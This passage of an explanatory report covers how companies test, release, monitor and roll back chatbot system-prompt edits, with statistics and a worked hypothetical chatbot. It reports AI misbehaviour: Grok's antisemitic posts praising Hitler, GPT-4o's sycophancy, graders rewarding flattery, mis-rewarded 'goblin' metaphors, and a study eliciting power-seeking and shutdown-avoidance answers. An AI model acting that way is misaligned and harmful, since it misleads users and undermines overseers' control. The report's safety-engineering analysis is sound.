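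The test therefore needs about 30,000 replies. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same figure but argues that smaller tests are not worthless. A clean result always sets an upper limit on the true rate. By the "rule of three", if none of $n$ replies is offensive, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A clean test of 1,000 replies therefore suggests that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are offensive. The true rate could still be many times the 1 in 10,000 the company hoped for.

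Comparing two versions of a prompt takes more replies than checking one. Suppose the old version offends once in 10,000 replies and the new one three times. With $n$ replies per version, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error (its typical random variation) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

To limit false alarms to 5%, engineers count a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To detect a real difference 80% of the time, they need the true difference to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.80 in total. Solving for $n$ gives

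$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.0004}{0.0002^2} \approx 78{,}000$$

replies per version. A test of that size would contain about 8 offensive replies from the old version and 23 from the new one. The formula is somewhat rough for such small counts, so a careful team would collect more.

By the same formula, engineers would need about 3,800 coding tasks per prompt version to reliably detect a drop from 70% of tasks solved to 67%. They could use fewer if they tested both versions on the same tasks, but a small evaluation could easily miss the drop.

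All these figures depend on the test cases being independent. In practice, people often write a few scenarios and vary the wording, so the replies resemble each other. If cases come in groups of $m$ and replies within a group have correlation $\rho$, the usual correction is to divide the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$. In one of Kaur's examples, with groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is only 29% of the nominal one. A thousand hostile threads made by writing 25 variations of each of 40 threads would then count as about 290 independent ones.

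#### Testing on hostile inputs

Engineers can avoid most of this cost by testing where offence is likely. If 5% of replies to hostile threads are offensive, a test has a 95% chance of finding at least one after

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

so 59 replies are enough. To tell a rate of 5% from one of 15%, about 140 replies per version suffice, compared with 78,000 for a tripling on ordinary traffic.

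The result is a rate for hostile threads, not for everything the chatbot posts. If one conversation in 500 is hostile and the rest never lead to offence, a rate of 5% in hostile threads is 1 in 10,000 overall. To convert the rate, a company has to know how common hostile threads are, and its test threads have to resemble the real ones. Kaur points out that a clean result on test inputs sets no limit on harm in real use unless some assumption connects the two.

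A hostile test set also contains only the kinds of hostility that someone thought to include. The best-known exchange in Grok's July 2025 incident began with a screenshot and the neutral question "Who is this lady?" Marlow's operators might well have classed that thread as ordinary traffic.

Testing only one reply per case can also mislead, because a model may answer the same message differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that judging Llama 3.1 8B on a single reply gave a different verdict from the majority of 20 replies for about 7.5% of prompts. For a fixed number of replies, testing more varied threads gives a better estimate of the overall failure rate, while repeating each thread shows which ones are most likely to go wrong.

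#### Forecasting from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use repeated replies to predict failures that a test is too small to reveal. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will respond badly to it, rather than recording whether the query produced a bad reply. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.1% can still look safe in an ordinary test.

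They then examine how fast the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. Each probability $p$ becomes a score $\psi$, and near the top of the range the scores tend to follow a straight line:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p), \qquad \ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

Here $\psi_n$ is the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger $n$.

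Suppose one in 100 of Marlow's test threads has at least a 0.1% chance of drawing an offensive reply, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. The values of $-\ln p$ are 6.9 and 4.6, so $-\ln p$ falls by a third each time the number of threads grows tenfold. Extending this trend gives 3.1 for one thread in 10,000 and 2.0 for one in 100,000, or probabilities of about 5% and 13%. The operators would learn that a few threads were likely to cause trouble after release, even though the worst threads in their test produced a bad reply only about once in 100 attempts.

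When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all sizes of test, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. These errors would be too large for choosing between two similar wordings, but a company could still use a forecast to find out that a clean test was misleading.

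In one of the experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants with different jobs and personalities. The researchers measured how likely the model was, under each prompt, to choose answers such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 where no prompt in the test set had made the unwanted answer more likely than not. The questions were multiple-choice, so the results may not apply to what a chatbot writes freely, and the researchers did not study insults.

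The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries after release as in the test. Grok's queries changed because many users began provoking it once they saw what it would post. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test, although they expect the method to work beyond that.

Measuring small probabilities also requires many samples. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of an unsafe reply with a one-in-a-million probability, which ten attempts per prompt will almost never reveal. The paper's method predicts how many replies a prompt can receive before the first unsafe one, and a low number means the prompt is risky.

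### How automated graders go wrong

Few companies will pay people to read 78,000 replies for each version of a prompt, so another model usually scores them. Such graders can be quite accurate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built one for sycophancy that agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 92% of examples (275 of 299).

That level of accuracy is enough for a common fault but not for a rare one. Suppose a grader catches 92% of offensive replies and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 replies with one offensive reply, the grader will flag about 100 harmless replies and probably the offensive one. If the rate of offensive replies triples, the share of flagged replies rises only from 1.01% to 1.03%. Engineers who relied on the flags alone would need about 4.8 million replies per version to detect the change, by the formula above.

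People can fix most of this by reading only the replies the grader flags, about 800 out of 78,000. If they remove all the false alarms, the required sample falls to about 85,000 replies per version. This is slightly above the original figure because the grader misses 8% of the offensive replies.

If the grader consistently misses a particular kind of offence, such as insinuation, having people check the flagged replies doesn't help, because they see only the replies it flags. Reading a random sample of unflagged replies can reveal the problem if it affects many of them, but will probably miss it if it is rare.

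A grader can also reward the wrong thing because of how its instructions describe a good reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with judges instructed either to emphasise or to suppress these values. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher with the judges that emphasised them. When the values were picked at random, the difference was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The increase was modest and came from one small model and values selected to produce it, but supportiveness is an obvious quality to ask for when grading tone.

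Agreement is hard to grade from tone alone. "You're right, and you should tell him so" is good advice if the user is right and sycophantic if they aren't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore gave their grader information about whether each user's claim was valid. A grader for bluntness would need similar information, because whether a harsh verdict on a business plan is fair or gratuitous depends on the plan.

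Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces this to training for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, in which the company had unknowingly given high rewards to such metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and that the habit spread to other personalities through later training. No evaluation score fell, since a single "little goblin" in an answer is harmless, and OpenAI noticed the pattern only after it had become obvious.

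## How should a prompt edit be reviewed, released and withdrawn?

Because tests miss some harmful edits, a company also has to limit how many users a new edit reaches and be able to undo it quickly. Software engineers face the same problem with configuration, the settings that change what a program does without changing its code. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices*, a chapter in its handbook on running large services, warns that a single setting can change a system dramatically and often goes live untested. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of 407 leaked or reconstructed prompts from 62 companies, also treats maintaining system prompts as a software engineering problem.

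Suppose users complain that Marlow hedges, and someone proposes adding "Be as direct as possible" to its base text. The narrower instructions in the rewriting example would probably work better, but a review process has to handle mediocre proposals too.

### Writing the edit down

Before anyone runs a test, the person proposing the edit fills in a short record.

| Entry | Marlow's record |
|---|---|
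| Purpose | When the available facts settle a question, answer it in the first sentence |
| Must not increase | Insults, generalisations about groups, refusals, factual errors |
| Difference from the old text | One sentence added to the base text, nothing removed |
| Owner | The product manager responsible for Marlow's tone |
| Second approver | A safety engineer who does not report to the owner |
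| Withdraw the edit if | Readers confirm 45 offensive replies in one day of the first release stage |
| Review date | Three months after release |

Developers seldom document prompt changes in detail. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects. Only 21.9% of the messages developers attached to these changes mentioned the prompt, and about 70% of those were as vague as "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts". These figures are approximate because a language model picked out the relevant messages. A large company may also keep better records than a volunteer project.

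The same study found 15 edits that made a prompt contradict itself. In one, developers asked for chapters of "a meaningful length and not short" and later added "Keep it short!" An approver who sees only the added sentence can't notice such a conflict. Marlow's approver should read the whole prompt, and would then see that it gives the chatbot three instructions that all push towards harshness when a user has switched on "straight talk". The approver might also object that "as possible" sets no limit.

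Requiring a second approval would probably have stopped the line about Musk and Trump that an xAI employee added in February 2025 without asking anyone. Approving each edit separately would also help, since xAI's reviewers reportedly missed that line before a larger update. The May 2025 edit would have been harder to prevent because someone circumvented the review. To stop an edit like that, the live system would have to reject any text without two recorded approvals.

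### Testing the assembled prompt

xAI's remedies of May 2025 amounted to version control, as *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) points out. Version control keeps every version of a file, but in July the harmful instructions came from a code update. Marlow's operators can guard against this with a test that doesn't even need a model. They keep a few sample requests, such as a private question, a public thread, and each of these with "straight talk" on and off. Whenever anyone changes a prompt file or the code that assembles the prompt, software builds the full text for every sample and shows reviewers how it differs from the previous version.

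The comparison should show one new sentence in every sample for the proposed edit. For the programmer who accidentally made "straight talk" the default, it would show two new sentences, even though the change was supposed to affect only a settings page. xAI's code update appended eleven instructions, which this comparison would very likely have revealed before release. How the comparison is displayed also matters. *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (2025) notes that GitHub's tools manage files line by line, which suits code better than loosely structured prose.

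The operators then run their evaluations on the assembled prompt, once for each model that will receive it. *AI Assurance* (2026) advises testing a new model with the existing prompt before changing the prompt, because otherwise engineers can't tell which change caused a problem. Anthropic released a length limit for Claude Code together with Opus 4.7, and the limit also affected two older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

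Pieces of a prompt can interfere with each other even if nobody has changed them. *Instruction Bleed* (2026) therefore recommends testing pieces in combination. It also recommends testing changes that should make no difference, such as reordering sections or changing the heading style. None of the systems it surveyed ran such tests. Marlow has few pieces, so its operators can test them all together. OpenClaw, a program for which users have written more than 10,000 add-on skills, has over 50 million possible pairs of skills, so only a sample can be tested.

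#### Looking beyond the average

An average score can hide the replies that a prompt edit made worse. *CASPER* (2026) argues that results for a whole set of tests are too general to help developers, and *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) recommends counting how many individual answers a prompt revision fixed and how many it broke. As an invented example, suppose Marlow's test set has 1,000 threads, 100 of them hostile, and readers judge whether each reply is acceptable.

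| | Hostile threads | Other threads | All threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable with the old prompt | 92 | 808 | 900 |
| Fixed by the edit | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Broken by the edit | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Acceptable with the new prompt | 62 | 843 | 905 |

The total rises by five, which looks like a small improvement. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the threads whose result changed. If the edit fixed $b$ threads and broke $c$, the statistic is

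$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. For all threads it is $25/85 \approx 0.29$, so the overall improvement could easily be chance. For the hostile threads it is $900/30 = 30$, which is very strong evidence of harm. Since a model can answer the same thread differently each time, the operators should also run the old prompt twice to learn how many results change without any edit.

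Developers also need both fixed tests and new ones. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of important cases and past failures, which software reruns after any change to the model, the prompt or the ranking of retrieved documents. But repeatedly adjusting a prompt to pass the same cases can produce one that works only on those cases, so *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises adding new examples regularly.

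Ablation is simple for this edit. The operators compare the full prompt with versions that lack the new sentence, the "straight talk" fragment, or both. xAI used experiments like these to trace Grok's posts to three lines, but only after the incident. If those experiments could reproduce the behaviour, running them before the release would presumably have exposed it. Ablation would not have helped OpenAI with GPT-4o, because its release tests did not measure sycophancy.

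### Releasing the edit in steps

If the edit passes, Marlow's staff use it first, and then a small share of the public does. Engineers call such a trial a canary. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails on 20% of the requests it receives but gets only 5% of the traffic, so 1% of all requests fail.

In the earlier worked example, a line about bluntness raised Marlow's rate of offensive replies from 0.25% to about 2%. At a million replies a day, that is about 17,500 more offensive ones. If the operators took four days to withdraw the line, as Anthropic did with its length limit, a full release would add about 70,000 offensive replies, and a release to 1% of traffic about 700.

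The soak period has to be long enough for operators to detect the harm. With 10,000 replies a day in the trial, a rise from about 25 offensive replies a day to about 200 would be obvious within a day. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 would take nearly eight days to detect reliably, because it requires about 78,000 replies per version. The trial should also cover both busy and quiet times, since people argue about different things on a Monday morning and a Saturday night.

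Google advises comparing the trial with other traffic from the same period rather than with the previous week. For a public chatbot, dividing traffic by thread is better than dividing it by user. If both versions replied in one thread, the old one could copy an insult from the new one, and the comparison would understate the damage.

Google also strongly advises running only one trial at a time. Claude Code's problems in spring 2026 show why. Anthropic had made three changes on different schedules, each affecting a different part of its traffic, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, the company struggled to distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in user feedback.

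A gradual release might have limited Grok's antisemitic posts to a small share of replies, but a screenshot of even one could still spread across a social network. A gradual release also helps only if someone measures the right thing, and OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update did not.

Edits that look harmless individually can also add up to a larger problem, which *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* calls prompt drift. If ten successive edits each lower accuracy by half a percentage point, each may look harmless when compared with the previous version, but the total loss is five points. Marlow's operators should also compare each new prompt with one from, say, six months earlier. They should use the review date to ask whether a line is still needed, since Tafreshipour and colleagues found that developers added material to prompts more than three times as often as they removed it.

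### Monitoring and a trigger fixed in advance

According to Marlow's record, staff should withdraw the edit if they confirm 45 offensive replies in one day of the trial. At the old rate, they would expect 25 a day, and would see 45 or more by chance on roughly one day in 5,000. At the new rate of 2%, there would be 45 after about 2,250 replies, which would take less than six hours.

Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder to explain away bad results. OpenAI, for example, had to weigh its testers' doubts about GPT-4o against good user ratings just before the release. A similar problem arose in monitoring after the launch of GPT-5.1, when OpenAI measured a 175% rise in ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin". The rise did not seem especially alarming at the time, but the habit had grown much worse a few months later. That word is harmless, but if insults increased in the same way, a threshold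 set beforehand would require someone to act on the first measurement.

Google automates many such decisions with software that, according to *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018), evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. The release process can then continue, roll back or alert a person. This works well for signals such as error messages, but insults are harder to count automatically because classifiers raise false alarms and miss insinuations. Complaint counts can also mislead, since users who dislike an edit could report harmless replies to get it withdrawn. A reasonable compromise is for software to pause the release when the number of flagged replies rises, and for people to read those replies before deciding what to do next.

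Some replies are bad enough that a single one should stop a release. Marlow's operators might add a second trigger that applies after one confirmed reply praising genocide. With such a rule, xAI's staff could have switched off the public @grok bot when it first praised Hitler on July 8. This kind of trigger would be much less useful for a problem like Claude Code's 3% drop on one evaluation, because users can't report that as a single bad reply.

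### What a rollback has to restore

Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, writes that Google's engineers assume every new release may contain bugs. Before releasing anything, they therefore need a way to undo it. For a chatbot, that means being able to restore the code that adds instructions to the prompt as well as the prompt file. If xAI had restored an earlier file on July 8 but kept the updated code, the code would have continued to append the retired instructions.

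Marlow's operators should store the base text, the fragments, the assembly code, the retrieval settings and the model version as one numbered release, and restore them together. Restoring only some of them could create an untested combination, such as an old prompt with a new model. The operators also need to log when each version went live because, as Google notes, the system isn't always using the latest saved configuration.

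Offensive posts stay online after a rollback until someone deletes them. Insults also remain in existing conversations, where the model may continue in the same manner even with the old prompt restored. After a serious failure, operators should therefore close the affected conversations or remove the bad replies from the model's input.

#### Why prompts are quicker to restore

A restored prompt can take effect with the next message, but an older model has to be running on many machines before traffic can move to it. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o and says it needed that time to keep the service stable and avoid creating new problems.

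How a company delivers the prompt can also affect how quickly it can withdraw an edit. *Managing Deployments in the Age of the Microservice* (Schaevitz, 2017) gives rough recovery times for different kinds of change at Google: about a minute for settings that a running service can reload, about an hour for new server software, and about a day for software on users' own devices. A prompt stored on a company's servers could be in the fastest group, while one built into an app could be in the slowest.

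In the best-documented cases, the companies took much longer than a minute.

| Change | How the company found out | What ended it | Time live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's retired instructions, July 2025 | Staff saw bad replies the next morning | xAI switched off the public bot | About 16 hours |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | User feedback and internal monitoring over a weekend | Rollback to the earlier model | About three days from full release to the start of the rollback, which took another 24 hours |
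| Claude Code's length limit, April 2026 | Ablations during an investigation of other complaints | Anthropic removed the line | Four days |
| Claude Code's bug that deleted old reasoning, March 2026 | User complaints | Anthropic corrected the code | 15 days |
| Claude Code's shorter default reasoning, March 2026 | User complaints | Anthropic restored the old default | 34 days |

Detecting the problem and deciding how to respond took most of the time in these cases. Anthropic says it reverted the length limit as soon as an evaluation showed the drop. It kept the shorter reasoning default for 34 days partly because it first tried making the setting easier to find, but most users stayed with the default. The times can't be used to rank the companies by competence, because praise of Hitler is much easier to notice than slightly worse programming.

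xAI's staff began investigating as soon as they noticed Grok's bad replies, according to the statement Engadget quotes. But they didn't need to know which lines were responsible to restore the version from before the weekend. Google recommends rolling back the suspect change because that is quicker and more likely to work than writing a temporary fix. xAI has not explained why it switched the bot off instead. It may not have had a complete earlier version ready, or the many edits that week may have made it unclear which version was safe.

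### Emergency edits

OpenAI first tried to fix GPT-4o's flattery with a prompt edit late on a Sunday night. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that all users were back on the earlier model by late Tuesday. If OpenAI had required a week of testing for every prompt edit, this temporary fix would have arrived after the rollback.

Companies often use the prompt this way. On July 15, 2025, xAI changed Grok 4's system prompt to stop it from searching for Musk's views, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). In 2026, OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause of the goblins, so it added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding assistant, to suppress them.

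An emergency edit can also introduce new problems. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of users' views on system prompts, reproduces lines that xAI added to one of Grok's prompts on July 12, 2025, the day it turned the public bot back on. In one, xAI told Grok never to "parrot the crap from context", which addressed the copied hate speech. In another, it wrote "You're okay with vulgarity." Adding that permission seems strange four days after Grok had praised Hitler, and a second reader might have questioned it.

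So the emergency route should be fast, but it doesn't have to be unchecked. For a fault in an earlier edit, Marlow's operators should first try a rollback. If that isn't possible and the replies are dangerous, they can switch off the public bot while they work. They need an emergency edit mainly when the fault is in the model and the older model will take hours to restore. Even then, they can keep most of the protection:

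- A second person reads the edit, if necessary at home by phone.
- Software compares the assembled prompt before and after the edit, which takes seconds.
- The operators run a short fixed test of hostile and ordinary threads, including the replies that caused the emergency.
- The edit goes to 10% of traffic for 15 minutes, which gives about 1,000 replies at Marlow's volume.
- The edit expires after three days unless it has passed the full review.

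These checks might add an hour, far less than the three days the GPT-4o update was live. They would catch a misplaced fragment or a severe change in tone, but probably not a small loss of accuracy or a rare insult. The expiry date matters because temporary lines are easy to forget, and a later model may not have the fault they were meant to correct.

An emergency route also bypasses the normal review, so someone like the person who edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 could misuse it. Using it should automatically alert several people. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, reorganised its "break glass" emergency access after two global outages in late 2025. It set up backup access to 18 important services and rehearsed the procedure with more than 200 staff in April 2026. It also began releasing most configuration changes gradually and withdrawing them automatically when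 its monitoring detects a problem. A chatbot company could rehearse similarly, for example by having staff restore last week's prompt at an unannounced time.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic's statement of April 2026 matches much of this process. The company promised to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue its ablations. It had also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and written guidance to keep an edit meant for one model from reaching others. More of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code, because people using an internal version can miss faults that customers see.

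Anthropic promised soak periods and gradual rollouts only for changes that "could trade off against intelligence". Someone has to recognise such a change in advance, and a line about tone, such as "Be as direct as possible", doesn't look like one, so it might skip both steps. The promise also covers Claude Code, not the system prompt of Anthropic's general chatbot, and doesn't mention tests for offensive replies.

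In May 2025, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence was an expert's impression and the A/B test results were good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch. These commitments cover model launches, and it is unclear whether edits to ChatGPT's system prompt go through the same process.

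OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates. Its public notes include some small ones, such as the January 2026 system prompt update. But users may still have to guess why ChatGPT's tone has changed. When it began to swear, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* offered its own theory of why. This doesn't prove that OpenAI failed to announce a change, since a user's settings or earlier conversations can also affect tone.

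No outside audit of either company's promises appears to be public. Outsiders can see some results, such as incidents and published prompts, but not whether a particular edit had a second approver or what its tests found. An auditor could check this with fairly little work by choosing ten recent edits at random from the live system's log and asking for the record, test results and approval for each. Choosing from that log rather than from the review files could also reveal edits that bypassed review.

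### The cost of delay

Slow reviews also harm users. While Marlow's operators test the new line, users still get evasive answers, including to questions about money or health. *Canarying Releases* describes the aim as releasing changes as quickly as possible while meeting the reliability users expect.

A rough calculation can help decide whether a soak period is worthwhile. Let $q$ be the probability that an edit is harmful, $h$ the daily harm if it is, and $b$ the daily benefit if it isn't. Suppose the soak period lasts $T$ days and reveals any harm, while without it the company would take $D$ days to withdraw a bad edit. Ignoring the small share of users in the trial, the soak period is worth its cost if

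$$q\,h\,D > (1-q)\,b\,T, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{h}{b} > \frac{(1-q)\,T}{q\,D}$$

If an edit has a 5% chance of being harmful and a bad edit takes four days to withdraw, a two-day soak period is worthwhile when a harmful edit does at least 9.5 times as much harm per day as a good one does good. For an eight-day period, the harm must be at least 38 times as great. Reducing hedging helps users modestly, while insults from a public bot can hurt many people, so a line about directness could easily justify two days and perhaps eight. A correction to an outdated fact, such as who is president, usually wouldn't justify either.

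Companies can reasonably have a faster route for minor edits, but the author alone shouldn't decide what counts as minor. The employee who told Grok to ignore certain sources apparently thought the line would help, and Anthropic's length limit looked like a matter of style. It is safer to make full review the default and let the second approver shorten it.

### Edits the leadership wants

Review is designed to catch mistakes and unauthorised changes, and it can do little to stop an edit that the head of the company wants. A second approver at xAI could have objected to the line about politically incorrect claims, but would have been working for Musk.

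Google has tried to give its reviewers some independence. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes launch coordination engineers, who advise product teams on releases. They belong to the department responsible for reliability, which gives them a reason to put reliability first. This works because Google's leadership wants reliable services. OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad behaviour similarly depends on its managers, who by one account overruled a warning about GPT-4o.

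A review can still make it harder to take such a decision carelessly. If Marlow's chief executive insists on "Be as direct as possible" despite poor results on the hostile threads, the record should include the test results, the approver's objection and the chief executive's name. The rollback trigger should stay in force, and nobody should be able to raise it during the release without a second signature. A determined chief executive can overrule these safeguards, but would have to do so in writing that a board, a regulator or a court might later read.
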